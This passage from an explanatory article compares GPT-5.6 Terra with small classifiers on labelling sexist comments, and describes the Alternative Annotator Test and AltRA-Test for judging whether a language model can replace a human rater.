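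GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were mostly false alarms (71% to 86%), while the small models' errors were more evenly split (42% to 58% false alarms). GPT-5.6 Terra also missed fewer of the comments that all three raters called sexist, 3% to 11% compared with 12% to 26% for the small models.

The researchers also read the comments that only one kind of model got wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra alone raised 89 false alarms, 35 of them on religious advice or remarks about modesty, such as a comment telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation. All three raters had called 23 of those 35 comments "not sexist". The small models alone missed 73 sexist comments, including 20 that prescribed roles for women or praised them in a patronizing way. A platform that chose between these models by macro-F1 would barely notice that GPT-5.6 Terra removes some religious discussion while the small models leave up some politely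 worded sexism.

Two of the three Moroccan raters called 53% to 54% of the test comments sexist, and the third called 35% sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the first two on 83% to 85% of comments and with the third on only 73%, while the small models' agreement with the three raters varied by at most 3 points. A model that flags many comments tends to agree more with raters who do the same, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Terra flags comments for the same reasons as the first two raters.

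Bazaid and Zubiaga also tested whether scoring against vote shares reveals more than scoring against majority labels. Asking GPT-5.6 Terra for a vote count instead of a yes-or-no answer reduced its average Manhattan distance from 0.467 to 0.398. Training the small models on soft labels usually brought them closer to the raters on contested comments but further away on unanimous ones, because it made their predictions less extreme overall. None of the models could reliably predict which comments would split the raters. The best had an AUC of 0.67, compared with about 0.60 for a simple model based on word counts and 0.5 for chance. The average distance can therefore improve even though a platform still can't tell which comments to send to human moderators.

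### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

Because human raters don't match the majority perfectly either, some researchers compare the model directly with a human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, do this by leaving out one rater at a time. For each comment $i$, let $S_i$ be the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the model or as the omitted rater $j$. They calculate

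$$\rho_j^{\text{model}} = \text{share of comments with } S_i(\text{model}) \ge S_i(j)$$

and the same share with the inequality reversed, $\rho_j^{\text{rater}}$. The model beats rater $j$ if $\rho_j^{\text{model}}$ is significantly larger than $\rho_j^{\text{rater}} - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the higher cost of human labels. If the model beats at least half of the raters, the researchers consider it justified to use the model in place of people.

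Leaving out the rater's own vote removes the advantage she had as a panel member. But the program that always answers "toxic" would also pass this test. If three raters each vote "toxic" at random 60% of the time, the program does at least as well as the omitted rater on 94% of comments, and she does at least as well as the program on 86%, counting ties for both. Calderon and colleagues propose modified versions of the test for datasets where one label dominates and for tasks where minority opinions matter.

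Their test needs the same raters to label many of the same comments, which is rare in crowdsourcing. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, avoid this by replacing one randomly chosen human label per comment with the model's. They then compare Krippendorff's alpha for the original panels, $R_h$, with alpha for the mixed panels, $R_m$. At their standard panel size, the model passes if they can show with 95% confidence that

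$$R_m + 0.1\,(1-R_h) > R_h$$

The model may therefore increase disagreement by up to 10%. On the TikTok comments with three votes, where alpha was 0.43, the mixed panels would need an alpha above about 0.37 to pass. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. This rules out the opening example, where alpha is about zero because the votes are unrelated to the comments.

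Researchers tested 18 language models on 20 datasets. With the best prompt for each model, 95 of 201 combinations (47%) passed, and the result depended mainly on the task. In many of the passing cases, the model increased agreement. That is useful when the goal is a reliable majority label, but a model can also increase agreement by matching the majority label on comments where a human rater would have dissented.

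Passing the test also doesn't justify replacing the whole panel. The test changes only one vote per comment, so the other human votes still record some of the disagreement. If the same model supplied all three votes, the votes would match on nearly every comment, and alpha would be close to 1 even if the labels reflected a standard that few people share.

Omar and colleagues note that a model can also pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters, because the test compares it with a typical rater from the whole pool. They suggest running the test separately within each group. For toxicity, every comment in the test would then need labels from at least three raters in the group, and an ordinary crowd seldom includes that many from a small group.
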